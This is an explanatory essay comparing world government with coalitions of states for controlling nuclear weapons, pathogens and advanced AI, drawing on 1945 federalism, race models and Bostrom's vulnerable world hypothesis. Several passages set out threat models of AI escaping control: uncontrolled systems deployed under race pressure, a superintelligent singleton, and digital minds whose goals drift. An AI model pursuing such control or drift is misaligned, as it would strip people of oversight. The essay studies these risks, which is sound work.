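# World government, coalitions of peaceful states, and the risks of transformative technology

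## The choices being compared

World government means a single authority above all states that can make binding rules and enforce them. No such government has ever existed. Thinkers have proposed one since antiquity for many reasons, but since 1945 the most prominent has been that some technologies may be too dangerous for rival states to hold. Nuclear weapons raised this worry first, and engineered pathogens and very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raise it too. All three are transformative technologies, meaning they are powerful enough to change the world's balance of power or its chances of survival.

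Other writers look for safety in a coalition of peaceful states rather than a world government. Such a coalition is a group of sovereign states that do not threaten one another and that act together, in this case to control a technology, with no government above them. The better option is the one that makes a global catastrophe less likely, including catastrophes that the arrangement itself could cause.

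### The argument of 1945

The problem starts with international anarchy, the term political scientists use for the absence of any authority above states. A world that is anarchic in this sense can still be peaceful for decades. But each state is sovereign, which means, on the general definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it has supreme authority within its territory, so no higher authority can settle a dispute between two states. Dante argued in the fourteenth century that two equal rulers in conflict need a third party who rules over both, in a passage that appears in the encyclopedia's *World Government* (2006).

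Emery Reves built a theory of war on this gap in *The Anatomy of Peace*. The book came out in 1945, a few months before the first atomic test, as Common Dreams points out, so it was not a response to the bomb. Goronwy Rees summarized the argument in *The Scapegoat* (1947), a hostile but careful review in The Spectator. In Reves's account, law reconciles people whose interests conflict inside a state. States obey no law in dealing with one another and follow their own interests, so a society of seventy-odd sovereign states is bound to be as violent as a society of individuals without law. That was tolerable while states had little to do with one another, but modern industry has pushed them into constant contact, and modern science makes each war more destructive than the last. Reves thought alliances and the United Nations could not help because they leave every member sovereign. The only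 remedy he saw was law above the states, with institutions able to enforce it.

The bombing of Hiroshima brought the argument a wider audience. In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, an article from the autumn of 1945, the physicist Albert Einstein recommended Reves's book and drew the same conclusion. Time reported that Raymond Swing ghost-wrote the piece. Einstein argued that the bomb had made an old problem more urgent rather than creating a new one, since war was certain to come as long as sovereign nations possessed great power. He thought that perhaps two-thirds of humanity might die in an atomic war, but that enough people and books would survive to start again.

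In *The Atomic Issue*, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1945) dismissed the ideas that the United States could keep the bomb secret or place the secret with some trustworthy body. Only a fraction of what went into the bomb was secret, and physicists had known the underlying principles for decades. Einstein agreed that the American lead would be short. He wrote that a bomb required people, materials and the decision to use them, and that other countries had those. Both men were right on this point, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The same reasoning applies to any technology that rests on published science. Secrecy cannot keep the knowledge from other states for long, so a plan for controlling the technology has to govern what states do.

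Einstein proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found a world government and hand over to it all their military strength. The Americans would also give it the secret of the bomb, but they should not give the secret to the Soviet Union beforehand, or to the United Nations. He compared that to giving a prospective business partner half your money at the start, when he might then set up a rival firm. The Soviets would write the first draft of the constitution to ease their distrust. Smaller countries could join or stay out.

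The new government would control all military matters. It could also intervene in countries where a minority oppressed a majority and so created the kind of instability that leads to war. Einstein named Argentina and Spain as examples, but he exempted the Soviet Union, even though he admitted that a minority ruled there. The exemption makes sense as a concession to get the Soviet Union to sign, but it is hard to defend on principle. Einstein said that he feared tyranny from a world government, but that he feared another war more. He added that if the powers did not create such a government by agreement, one of them would eventually impose it by winning a war.

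For a few years this was close to mainstream opinion in the United States. Jon Yoder's *The United World Federalists*, a history of the largest group in the movement, cites a 1946 Gallup poll in which 52 percent of Americans favoured taking part in abolishing national armed forces, with an international police force to keep the peace, and 24 percent were opposed. Five organisations merged to form the United World Federalists in February 1947, and by 1949 the group had 45,000 paying members in 720 chapters. Connecticut's voters endorsed its position in 1948 by 130,548 to 11,467. *JFK, One World or None* (Wofford and Daley, 2014) recounts that 91 members of the House of Representatives, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution in June 1949 to develop the United Nations into a world federation "with defined and limited powers adequate to preserve peace". Twenty-one senators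 also sponsored it.

The campaign's supporters shared a slogan that hid many disagreements about substance. *Splitting the Atom and Uniting the World* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis on the atomic scientists' part in the campaign, describes pacifist internationalists competing with more pragmatic scientists whose main aim was international control of nuclear energy. Support was also shallow. State legislatures began to withdraw their endorsements around 1950, when nationalist groups attacked the federalists as subversive, and by about 1956 membership had fallen to 17,000. Wofford and Daley attribute the decline to the Cold War and the arms race. Yoder puts more of the blame on the federalists themselves, who answered the attacks by proving their patriotism and stopped making their case against the nation-state.

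The argument had weaknesses that better campaigning could not have fixed. Rees observed that Monaco is sovereign and threatens nobody. Only two of the seventy-odd states endangered world peace, and they were dangerous because of their power, which legal sovereignty measures poorly. This objection seriously weakens Reves's argument but weakens Einstein's much less, because Einstein had spoken of sovereign nations *possessing great power* and had built his plan around the three that did. Other critics said that the federalists had the order of events backwards. Harold Bradley argued that a government works when its people already feel they are a community, as Americans did after their revolution and the world's people did not after 1945.

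Early federalists warned that the world would "federate or disintegrate" within a few years. *The Development of United World Federalist Thought and Policy*, an article published ten years after Reves's book, records that neither had happened. A disaster that is unlikely in any one year can easily fail to occur in a decade, so its absence counts more against the federalists' timetable than against their diagnosis. The decade does refute their claim that there was no other choice, on which they had relied heavily.

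### From rival states to a world state

There were other choices, and there still are. Three questions separate them: who decides, who enforces the decisions, and who can leave.

| World order | Who decides | Who enforces | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival states balancing each other | Each state for itself | Each state, with its own arms and its allies | Nobody has joined anything |
| Treaties on single technologies | The signatories, by consent, on one subject | The signatories, sometimes with inspectors | Usually any signatory, after giving notice |
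| Coalition of peaceful states | The members together, each still sovereign | The members, by joint pressure | Any member |
| Federation | A common government, on a fixed list of matters | The common government, or all members jointly against an offender | In the strict versions, nobody |
| World state | One government, on any matter | The same government, which holds all armed force | Nobody |
| Rule by one dominant power | The dominant power | The dominant power | Whoever grows strong enough to defy it |

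The last column matters because a state that can leave a treaty will be most tempted to do so when the technology has become most valuable. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher of sovereignty, thought leagues between states lawful and "profitable for the time they last", but the standing complaint against treaties is that they last only for a time. The designers of stricter schemes have therefore tried to stop members from leaving. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed an irrevocable alliance of European princes with a permanent congress to settle their disputes. If a prince defied the congress, the others would declare him a public enemy and attack him at common expense.

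In a 1947 article quoted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), Einstein said that no country should be able to secede from a world government once it had joined, and he acknowledged that civil war was therefore one of the risks. Enforcement against a large member of a federation looks much like a war between states, whatever its legal status.

An institution's name does not always show where it belongs in the table. The United Nations has a charter and nearly universal membership, but its Security Council can act against an aggressor only if none of the five permanent members vetoes the action. For those five, the United Nations works more like a treaty than a federation. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, would have removed that veto for atomic matters and so moved this one technology well down the table.

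A coalition of peaceful states falls between the treaty and the federation, and is the hardest of the six to define. *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), by the political scientist Charles Kupchan, describes a middle ground where states keep a weakened form of sovereignty and have an identity that is "communal but not common". The members still have power, but they bind and limit it, and they neither use it on each other nor hand it to a central institution. Immanuel Kant's pacific federation of 1795 is the classic version. Despite its name, it was to have no power like that of a state.

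A federation keeps its member states and leaves them everything not on the list, while a world state does not have to do either. Anacharsis Cloots, a radical of Kant's day, wanted to replace all sovereign states with one republic of all humanity. A federation or a world state counts as world government only if it covers the globe, so a federation of a few neighbours does not qualify.

A single dominant power can rule without a constitution or consent. Einstein said this should be avoided, but some of his contemporaries were less sure. In *The Bomb and Civilization*, written within days of Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945) hoped that the next world war would leave one power strong enough to establish "a peaceful hegemony" over everyone else.

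### Singletons

World government, whether by federation or by conquest, is one kind of singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

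A singleton need not be a government. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a superintelligent machine (one that far exceeds people at most cognitive work) if no one else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Such a machine might be almost invisible in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. Bostrom also gives the example of a moral code whose followers favour other followers. If enough people adopted the code and could detect those who broke it, everyone else would have a selfish reason to adopt it, and the world would end up with one coordinated agency and no ruler. A singleton can also contain a great variety of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

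A world government is also not automatically a singleton. Bostrom's example is a government of the Earth with independent space colonies within reach. Einstein's 1945 plan would have let small countries stay outside the world government, which would then have been a singleton only if it could have stopped them from building bombs. The same test applies to a federation that could lose a civil war to one of its own members.

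According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which everyone would gain if all held back but anyone who held back alone would be worse off. He thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands to city-states to nation states and regional alliances. That trend is weak evidence for a forecast, and he calls the question open.

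### Two kinds of coalition

People who recommend "a coalition" to control a dangerous technology can mean two nearly opposite things. One is a democratic coalition, a coalition of peaceful states that admits only democracies, so its members pool their strength and leave the main rival outside. The other is a rivals' agreement, in which states that distrust each other, such as the United States and China, agree to limit a technology. A rivals' agreement includes the main rival and has to work without trust, so its central difficulty is verification (how each party checks that the others comply).

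Yoder describes how the federalists of the 1940s fought over this same choice of members, though they wanted to build a government. Clarence Streit proposed a federal union of the North Atlantic democracies, arguing that like-minded countries could unite at once. The United World Federalists responded in 1947 by dissociating themselves from anyone who would exclude the Soviet Union. Alan Cranston, later their president, said that people set up governments because they have to live together and find it hard to do so peacefully, so a government only for the like-minded misses the purpose. Frederick Schuman thought a union of one bloc was more likely to cause a war than to prevent one.

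Reves was ready to begin with two or more democracies. If the Soviet Union refused to join and war followed, he wrote, "at least let it be civil war", fought for an ideal. Rees thought this an absurd conclusion for a book about how to avoid war, and it is hard to disagree with him.

Yet the universal version also had a flaw, which an editor of the *Christian Century* pointed out in 1948. The Americans could count on far more votes in the General Assembly than the communist bloc. If the Soviet Union gave up its veto, a majority might one day vote to legalize an atomic attack on it. The federalists had no good answer for a rival worried about being outvoted in a common authority. By 1951 they had endorsed a partial federation in case the Soviet Union could not or would not take part.

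### Four kinds of harm

Judging the options means looking at four kinds of harm. War is the one that Einstein and Reves had in mind. Accidents under competitive pressure happen when a state or company that fears falling behind skips precautions and loses control of something it has built. Misuse by small groups can happen without a hostile government. The physicist E. U. Condon foresaw it in 1946 when he wrote about nuclear terrorism, which he called "the new technique of private war". Permanent tyranny is oppressive rule that nobody, inside or outside, can ever end.

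Reducing the first three harms may increase the risk of the fourth, because an authority strong enough to prevent wars, reckless races and private attacks may also be strong enough to make itself impossible to remove. Einstein could be fairly confident that tyranny was a lesser evil than war because he thought every government was evil to some extent and had no reason to expect a bad one to last forever. Bostrom, however, thinks surveillance and other security technologies might let a singleton prevent every internal challenge and so remain stable forever.

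Very advanced AI could produce all four harms. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate everyone else) has a motive to strike first. The race for that advantage also tempts developers to deploy systems they cannot yet control. The finished systems could help a handful of people build weapons that now require the resources of a state, and could let a government watch its whole population closely enough to stop any opposition before it forms.

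## How rivalry between states raises the risk, and what one authority could stop

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model to study accidents under competitive pressure. They had teams of AI developers in mind, but noted that the model fits any technology race where finishing first brings a large advantage, so the teams can also be states.

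### The race model

Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building the technology. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and builds the technology. The winner's safety level is the probability that the technology works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk because the losers never finish.

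A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. If its enmity is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if its enmity is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's safety *s*, its lead in capability *d* and the enmity between the teams *e*. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level more than *d* below the leader's. It has two options:

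- It can undercut the leader. It then wins with safety just below *s* − *d*, so this option is worth about *s* − *d*.
- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).

A rival gains by undercutting the leader when *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, or at 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. This is the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

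With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The follower gains nothing by undercutting the leader on safety, because its expected payoff is 0.2 either way. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can take complete precautions and there is no risk.

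The leader wins in all of these cases, and the danger comes from the safety it gives up to stay ahead. If the teams are evenly matched, any enmity between them drives safety to zero, much as two identical shops can undercut each other until neither makes a profit.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information. The table below applies the paper's formulas to a race with maximal enmity, in which each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

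| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team has a reason to gamble if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. A team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' capabilities has neither reason. Extra teams increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble and a large field is unlikely to have a weak winner.

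In the model, there are two ways to reduce the risk. One is to have fewer teams, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. A world government could take this to its limit by allowing only one project, which would have no rivals. The other is to reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, as a coalition of peaceful states would try to do. Enmity does not have to disappear, since complete safety only requires that it be no larger than the lead. So the model gives no reason to prefer a world government to a coalition whose members trust each other, unless the members are so evenly matched that even slight distrust is dangerous.

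### Luck, secrecy and restraint

The finding about information seems to weaken the case for any agreement that relies on inspectors, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the state with the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a version with two states. The probability of winning rises with the gap between the scores, at a rate they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 88 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 10.

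Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because cutting corners on safety then does more to raise a state's chance of winning. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if the gap is wide but cut safety drastically to win if it is narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so a race in which both states' capabilities are public is usually safer than one in which each state knows only its own.

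The history of the first atomic bomb supports this revision. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged a delay for more calculations. The American government pressed on, partly because it did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

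It is less clear which kind of race AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology extends an existing one, because developers then know how effort turns into results. If very advanced AI comes mainly from scaling up known methods, openness between close rivals could raise the risk.

A large lead does not always reduce the risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when the rivalry is moderate or the trailing state is not very capable, that state holds off on using a risky technology unless it catches up. But as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize this line of work, a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high, although it lowers the risk when enmity is low.

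Unlike these races, the one modeled in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has no finish line. Two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits.

If the danger is low compared with the profits, both firms race at full speed. If it is high, they pace themselves even without a government to make them. The firm in front stops once it is some distance ahead of safety research and waits for the research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger either pattern can last, so what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms they study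 care only about lost profits, so a government that also cared about the deaths would have more reason to hold back.

This seriously weakens the claim that only an authority above the rivals can stop a race, but two problems remain. First, the firms in the model keep racing when the risk is low, even though racing carries them further and further ahead of safety research, and a risk of just 1 percent a year adds up to about 63 percent over a century. Second, if a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more attractive to race while the rival holds back. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a related problem. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop, and if the firms cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition in which each waits for the others to give up. An authority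 might be needed here more to inspect the firms than to command them.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A race between a few developers is only one way technology could become too dangerous for a divided world. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

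Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for more than a decade.

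He says it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Type of vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Would better policing inside states help? | Would governance above states help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1: mass destruction becomes easy | Easy nukes | Yes, it is essential | Yes, if some states fail to police |
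| Type-2a: powerful actors have a reason to cause mass destruction | Safe first strike | Little, and it could make things worse | Yes, it is essential |
| Type-2b: many people have a reason to do slight damage that adds up | Worse global warming | Usually little | Yes, it is essential |
| Type-0: a technology has a hidden danger | Surprising strangelets | No | Not by itself |

Bostrom's "easy nukes" example imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found a way to make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Szilard could not have kept the discovery secret for long, since he would have had to explain the danger to persuade his colleagues not to publish. A government could not have confiscated all the glass and metal either.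 Biology could produce something worse, such as a pathogen that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after a single release.

If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which Bostrom considers a plausible minimum, the world has about 8,000 such people. Threats of punishment do not deter them, so the police would have to catch every one of them before they act. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. As he acknowledges, the same system would be very useful to a tyrant. If the weapon was a contagious disease, one country that refused to adopt the system, perhaps because of a constitutional right to privacy, could endanger everyone else. Global governance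 would then be necessary to make every state police its own population.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual instead. He thinks totalitarianism radicalizes many of the people in this group, so opposing totalitarian movements would reduce their number. His main illustration is a character in a science-fiction novel, so the evidence for a large effect is thin. Bostrom thinks that halving the residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or a billion, and therefore how small the residual would have to be. Ćirković's argument still counts against heavy surveillance, since police states might create some of the enemies they are looking for.

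Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario involves a handful of states rather than thousands of individuals. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and strike back, partly because submarines were so hard to find. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track, in a world where missile launches are hard to detect. Only the side that struck first would survive, so fear alone could start a war. He suggests that biological weapons, swarms of killer drones or AI might one day create the same situation.

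Better policing at home does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because states with more control over their people can also wage larger wars. A global authority could ban the weapons and send inspectors, or keep an arsenal of its own in case a state cheated. Bostrom also observes that the situation would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Since only a few states are involved, a change of attitude in those few would help a great deal. A coalition of peaceful states is supposed to work this way, though Bostrom thinks the change would be hard to bring about.

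Bostrom illustrates the race model by asking what would have happened if Teller's colleagues had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed another ten years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would not. A single authority over both countries could have waited the ten years, and this is probably the clearest case for such an authority in the discussion.

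In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is so sensitive that emissions would heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. No single actor can do much harm, but each country gains by leaving the costly cuts to others. Appeals to conscience would achieve little. Bostrom guesses that if an action saved people even 1 percent of their income, half the world might take it, even though the combined result would be ruinous. A global authority could compel every state to do its part. Police would not need to watch individuals closely, because dangerous emissions take years to build up and the authorities can punish polluters afterwards.

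The last type is a plain mistake. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Bostrom's invented example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into "strange matter". By definition, the key actors in cases of this type would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they would all believe that the benefits outweighed the costs.

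No form of government can prevent a mistake that everyone agrees to make. But a world government that decided against an experiment could stop it everywhere, whereas in a divided world one incautious state could cause a disaster even if all the others were careful. On the other hand, a united world might have fewer independent scientists with a reason to look for the error. Ćirković's other proposal, to map possible technologies in advance and mark the dangerous ones, is meant to reduce this kind of ignorance. Such a map would be useful under any world order, if it could be made.

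### The argument from lead time

Bostrom argues that if states wait until a black ball appears before building the necessary institutions, they may not have time. States need years to agree that they have a problem, negotiate a solution and set up an organization, and one reluctant country can delay the process for decades. Disaster could follow the first clear sign of danger much sooner than that. If a laboratory published a result one week and a blogger explained the next week how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction, governments would have hours or days to act. Bostrom therefore suggests that a state could build a surveillance system in advance and leave most of the system's powers unused.

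His historical evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers understood that they might destroy each other, and they could have reduced the risk and saved more than ten trillion dollars by getting rid of most of their nuclear weapons. Yet after several decades of effort they achieved only limited disarmament. This is good evidence that fear does not produce cooperation quickly, but weaker evidence that failing to cooperate leads to disaster, since there was no nuclear war. Some scholars attribute that mostly to luck, but others disagree.

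The argument also requires people to design an institution before they know what it must control. Bostrom accepts that the case for acting is only about as strong as the hypothesis is likely, and that he omits most of the drawbacks. His argument is therefore one reason for stronger global governance, to be weighed against the reasons to fear it.

### Three ways to lower the risk of extinction

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has about a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed that high each century, the cumulative risk would reach 84 percent over a thousand years. Jebari and Adler argue, without relying on an unknown future invention, that a "world system of governance" would lower the risk in three ways.

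Great powers would be less likely to fight each other under a single world authority. Only a war between great powers is likely to involve enough nuclear weapons to threaten the whole species. According to studies that Jebari and Adler cite, even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, with their current arsenals, would probably not cause a nuclear winter severe enough for human extinction.

The second concern is competition short of war. Great powers that feel threatened develop dangerous weapons and neglect safety. Jebari and Adler's examples are the American nuclear programme and the Soviet bioweapons programme, which accidentally released anthrax in 1979. They expect the same pressure to affect AI. Their argument matches the race model's conclusion and adds some historical support.

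The third route is cooperation against dangers that do not come from war. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries hoarded protective equipment and spread disinformation about foreign vaccines. Such behaviour would be far more serious in a pandemic that could kill everyone. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that, without trusted global institutions, even a defence such as a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the risk of extinction. A world system of governance could also free some of the money that states spend on their armed forces, which came to $2.4 trillion in 2023, though governments might not spend it on reducing other risks.

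The argument is sound but limited, because its definition already contains part of its conclusion. Jebari and Adler define a world system of governance as a set of institutions that would significantly reduce the risk of war between states, have an authority that people accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. Institutions with those effects would obviously make extinction less likely, but it is difficult to know whether people could build any that have them. Jebari and Adler acknowledge that the size of the reduction is hard to predict.

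Their definition also covers both a voluntary union of sovereign states and a world state with a monopoly of force. They treat the two as similar for reducing extinction risk, so their argument gives no reason to prefer either. They also describe a design by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who opposes a world state. He wants institutions that slow the use of nuclear weapons and require several separate authorities to agree to it, so that no single centre ever controls all the weapons.

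### Competition without a catastrophe

The harms described so far would be sudden. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers a slower process, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He calls the result an evolutionary future.

His main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. No one chose this change for humanity, and no one could have prevented it, because global coordination was impossible in the Stone Age.

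Assadi thinks that something similar could happen with digital minds (software that thinks and makes decisions). If companies and states could copy and modify them, competition would favour the ones that worked hardest, and over many generations the minds' goals might drift away from anything people care about. Each change would have made sense for whoever made it, and there would have been no particular day on which anyone lost control of a machine.

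He thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable or militarily useful but harmful in the long run. States could coordinate strongly enough to do the same without a world government. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked, the way hunter-gatherers on remote islands did until farmers had ships that could reach them.

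If an evolutionary future is inevitable without at least one of the three, its probability is at least the chance that there will be no world government, multiplied by the chance that coordination will then fail and the chance that defence will then have no strong advantage. Someone who put each of these at one half would have to accept at least a one in eight chance. These inputs are guesses, so the result is uncertain too. Assadi argues that a person must be very confident about at least one of the three to dismiss the possibility.

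He claims only that a world government would make it possible to avoid an evolutionary future. Its leaders would still need to understand the long-run effects of their decisions and choose well. The government would also have to last, since one that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have controlled only a small part of the time the Earth has left. The argument is uncomfortable because it gives a reason to want a government that nobody can remove.

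The harm is also harder to judge than an extinction. Competition produced much of what people value in the modern world, and Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. He notes that many countries keep policies that put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He suspects that this freedom may be temporary because it comes from rapid growth and constant technological change. He may be right, but a few centuries of exceptions are a reason to doubt that competition always determines what states do.

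### Rivalry inside a single state

Most of these arguments rest on the assumption that a common government would end competition among the groups it governs. In the race model, the danger depends on the number of teams, how close they are and how much they dislike each other's success, and sharing a government does not by itself change any of these. A world state whose ministries, provinces or companies raced each other would face the same danger, and a faction that expected to lose might start a civil war.

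Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied such a race between companies. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety as it tries to be first to build AGI (AI that matches people at most cognitive work). When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a certain number of companies, they race even though they expect that reaching AGI would leave them worse off.

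The present AI race shows that a common government is not enough unless it is willing to act. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced systems, and Fudenberg and Koh recount that the heads of several other American AI firms soon voiced support. One obstacle they describe is that each firm may expect that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. All of these firms are subject to American law, so an authority that could settle the matter already exists.

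A world government might be more willing than a national one to restrain a race within its borders. One reason a national government might tolerate such a race is fear of losing to a foreign country, and a world government would have no foreign rival. It would also have tools that separate states lack in dealing with each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model of a race within one country in which taxes on risky development and well-designed government purchasing lead the competitors to cooperate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add mergers between companies, limits on resources and a cautious public project to these tools. Rivalry is therefore easier to manage inside a state, provided that companies do not gain control of the government that is supposed to restrain them.

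### A narrower authority

Controlling one dangerous technology may not require a government with power over everything. Bostrom asks only for institutions that can prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate the development of potential black balls and deal with the very worst problems of shared resources. These institutions would not need the power to make states cooperate on other matters.

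Some arrangements of this kind could work without coercion. *The IAEA Solution* is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds to be seeking nuclear weapons. The paper models a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcement, because both sides do better by keeping it. When the rewards for being ahead are high, though, it works only if the gap between the two states falls within certain ranges, so it may be unavailable in the race where it would matter most. Assadi cites a success in another field, where states with no authority above them agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

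The narrow solution is attractive for dealing with "safe first strike" and races, where only a few states are involved and inspectors know roughly what to look for. Even in these cases, the authority's role could grow beyond what its founders intended. If it kept the world's only nuclear arsenal to deter cheating, it could also use it to get its way on other subjects.

A single-purpose authority is much less attractive against "easy nukes", bombs made of glass, metal and a battery, because it would have to watch everyone who owned those things. States that rely on a separate authority for each technology also have to negotiate a new one whenever a new danger appears, and Bostrom argued that they might not have years to do it. A world government would already be in place, along with any dangers it had created.

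## How a world government could itself become a catastrophe

Most of the things that limit a bad government's power or end its rule today depend on other countries. Its people can move abroad and take their money with them, a foreign army can defeat it, and its officials can see that people elsewhere live better. A bad world government would face none of these checks, though its leaders would still die and their successors might change course.

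Ordinary people can limit a government's power by emigrating. Ilya Somin (2017), in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, supports globalization but opposes global government, because people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet" against it. Elections would be a poor substitute. In the version of the article published by the Cato Institute, Somin warns that voter ignorance would be worse under a world government than in national democracies. One vote among several billion would count for almost nothing, so voters would have even less reason to learn about what they were voting on.

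A federal world government could keep part of this freedom if its provinces made most of their own laws and people could move between them. Americans who dislike one state's taxes can move to another state, but they would still be subject to federal law. A world federation's provinces could have different laws only as long as the central government allowed it.

### Caplan's argument

"The totalitarian threat", the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), makes the best-known case that a world government could turn into permanent tyranny. Caplan uses "totalitarian" for a government that tries to remake how people think and behave, whereas an authoritarian one mostly wants to stay in power. Remaking people requires an official ideology, police terror, and control of the media, the army and the economy. Totalitarian governments killed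 more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the worst of them were short-lived. Caplan asks whether they were short-lived because of something inherent in the system or just by luck.

He thinks it was mostly luck. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home after he became dictator, and only military defeat removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Communist rule was very secure while both men were starving millions of people. Reform came later, when conditions were better, and it came from new leaders. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and the Soviet Union fell apart after its leaders chose a reformer, Mikhail Gorbachev.

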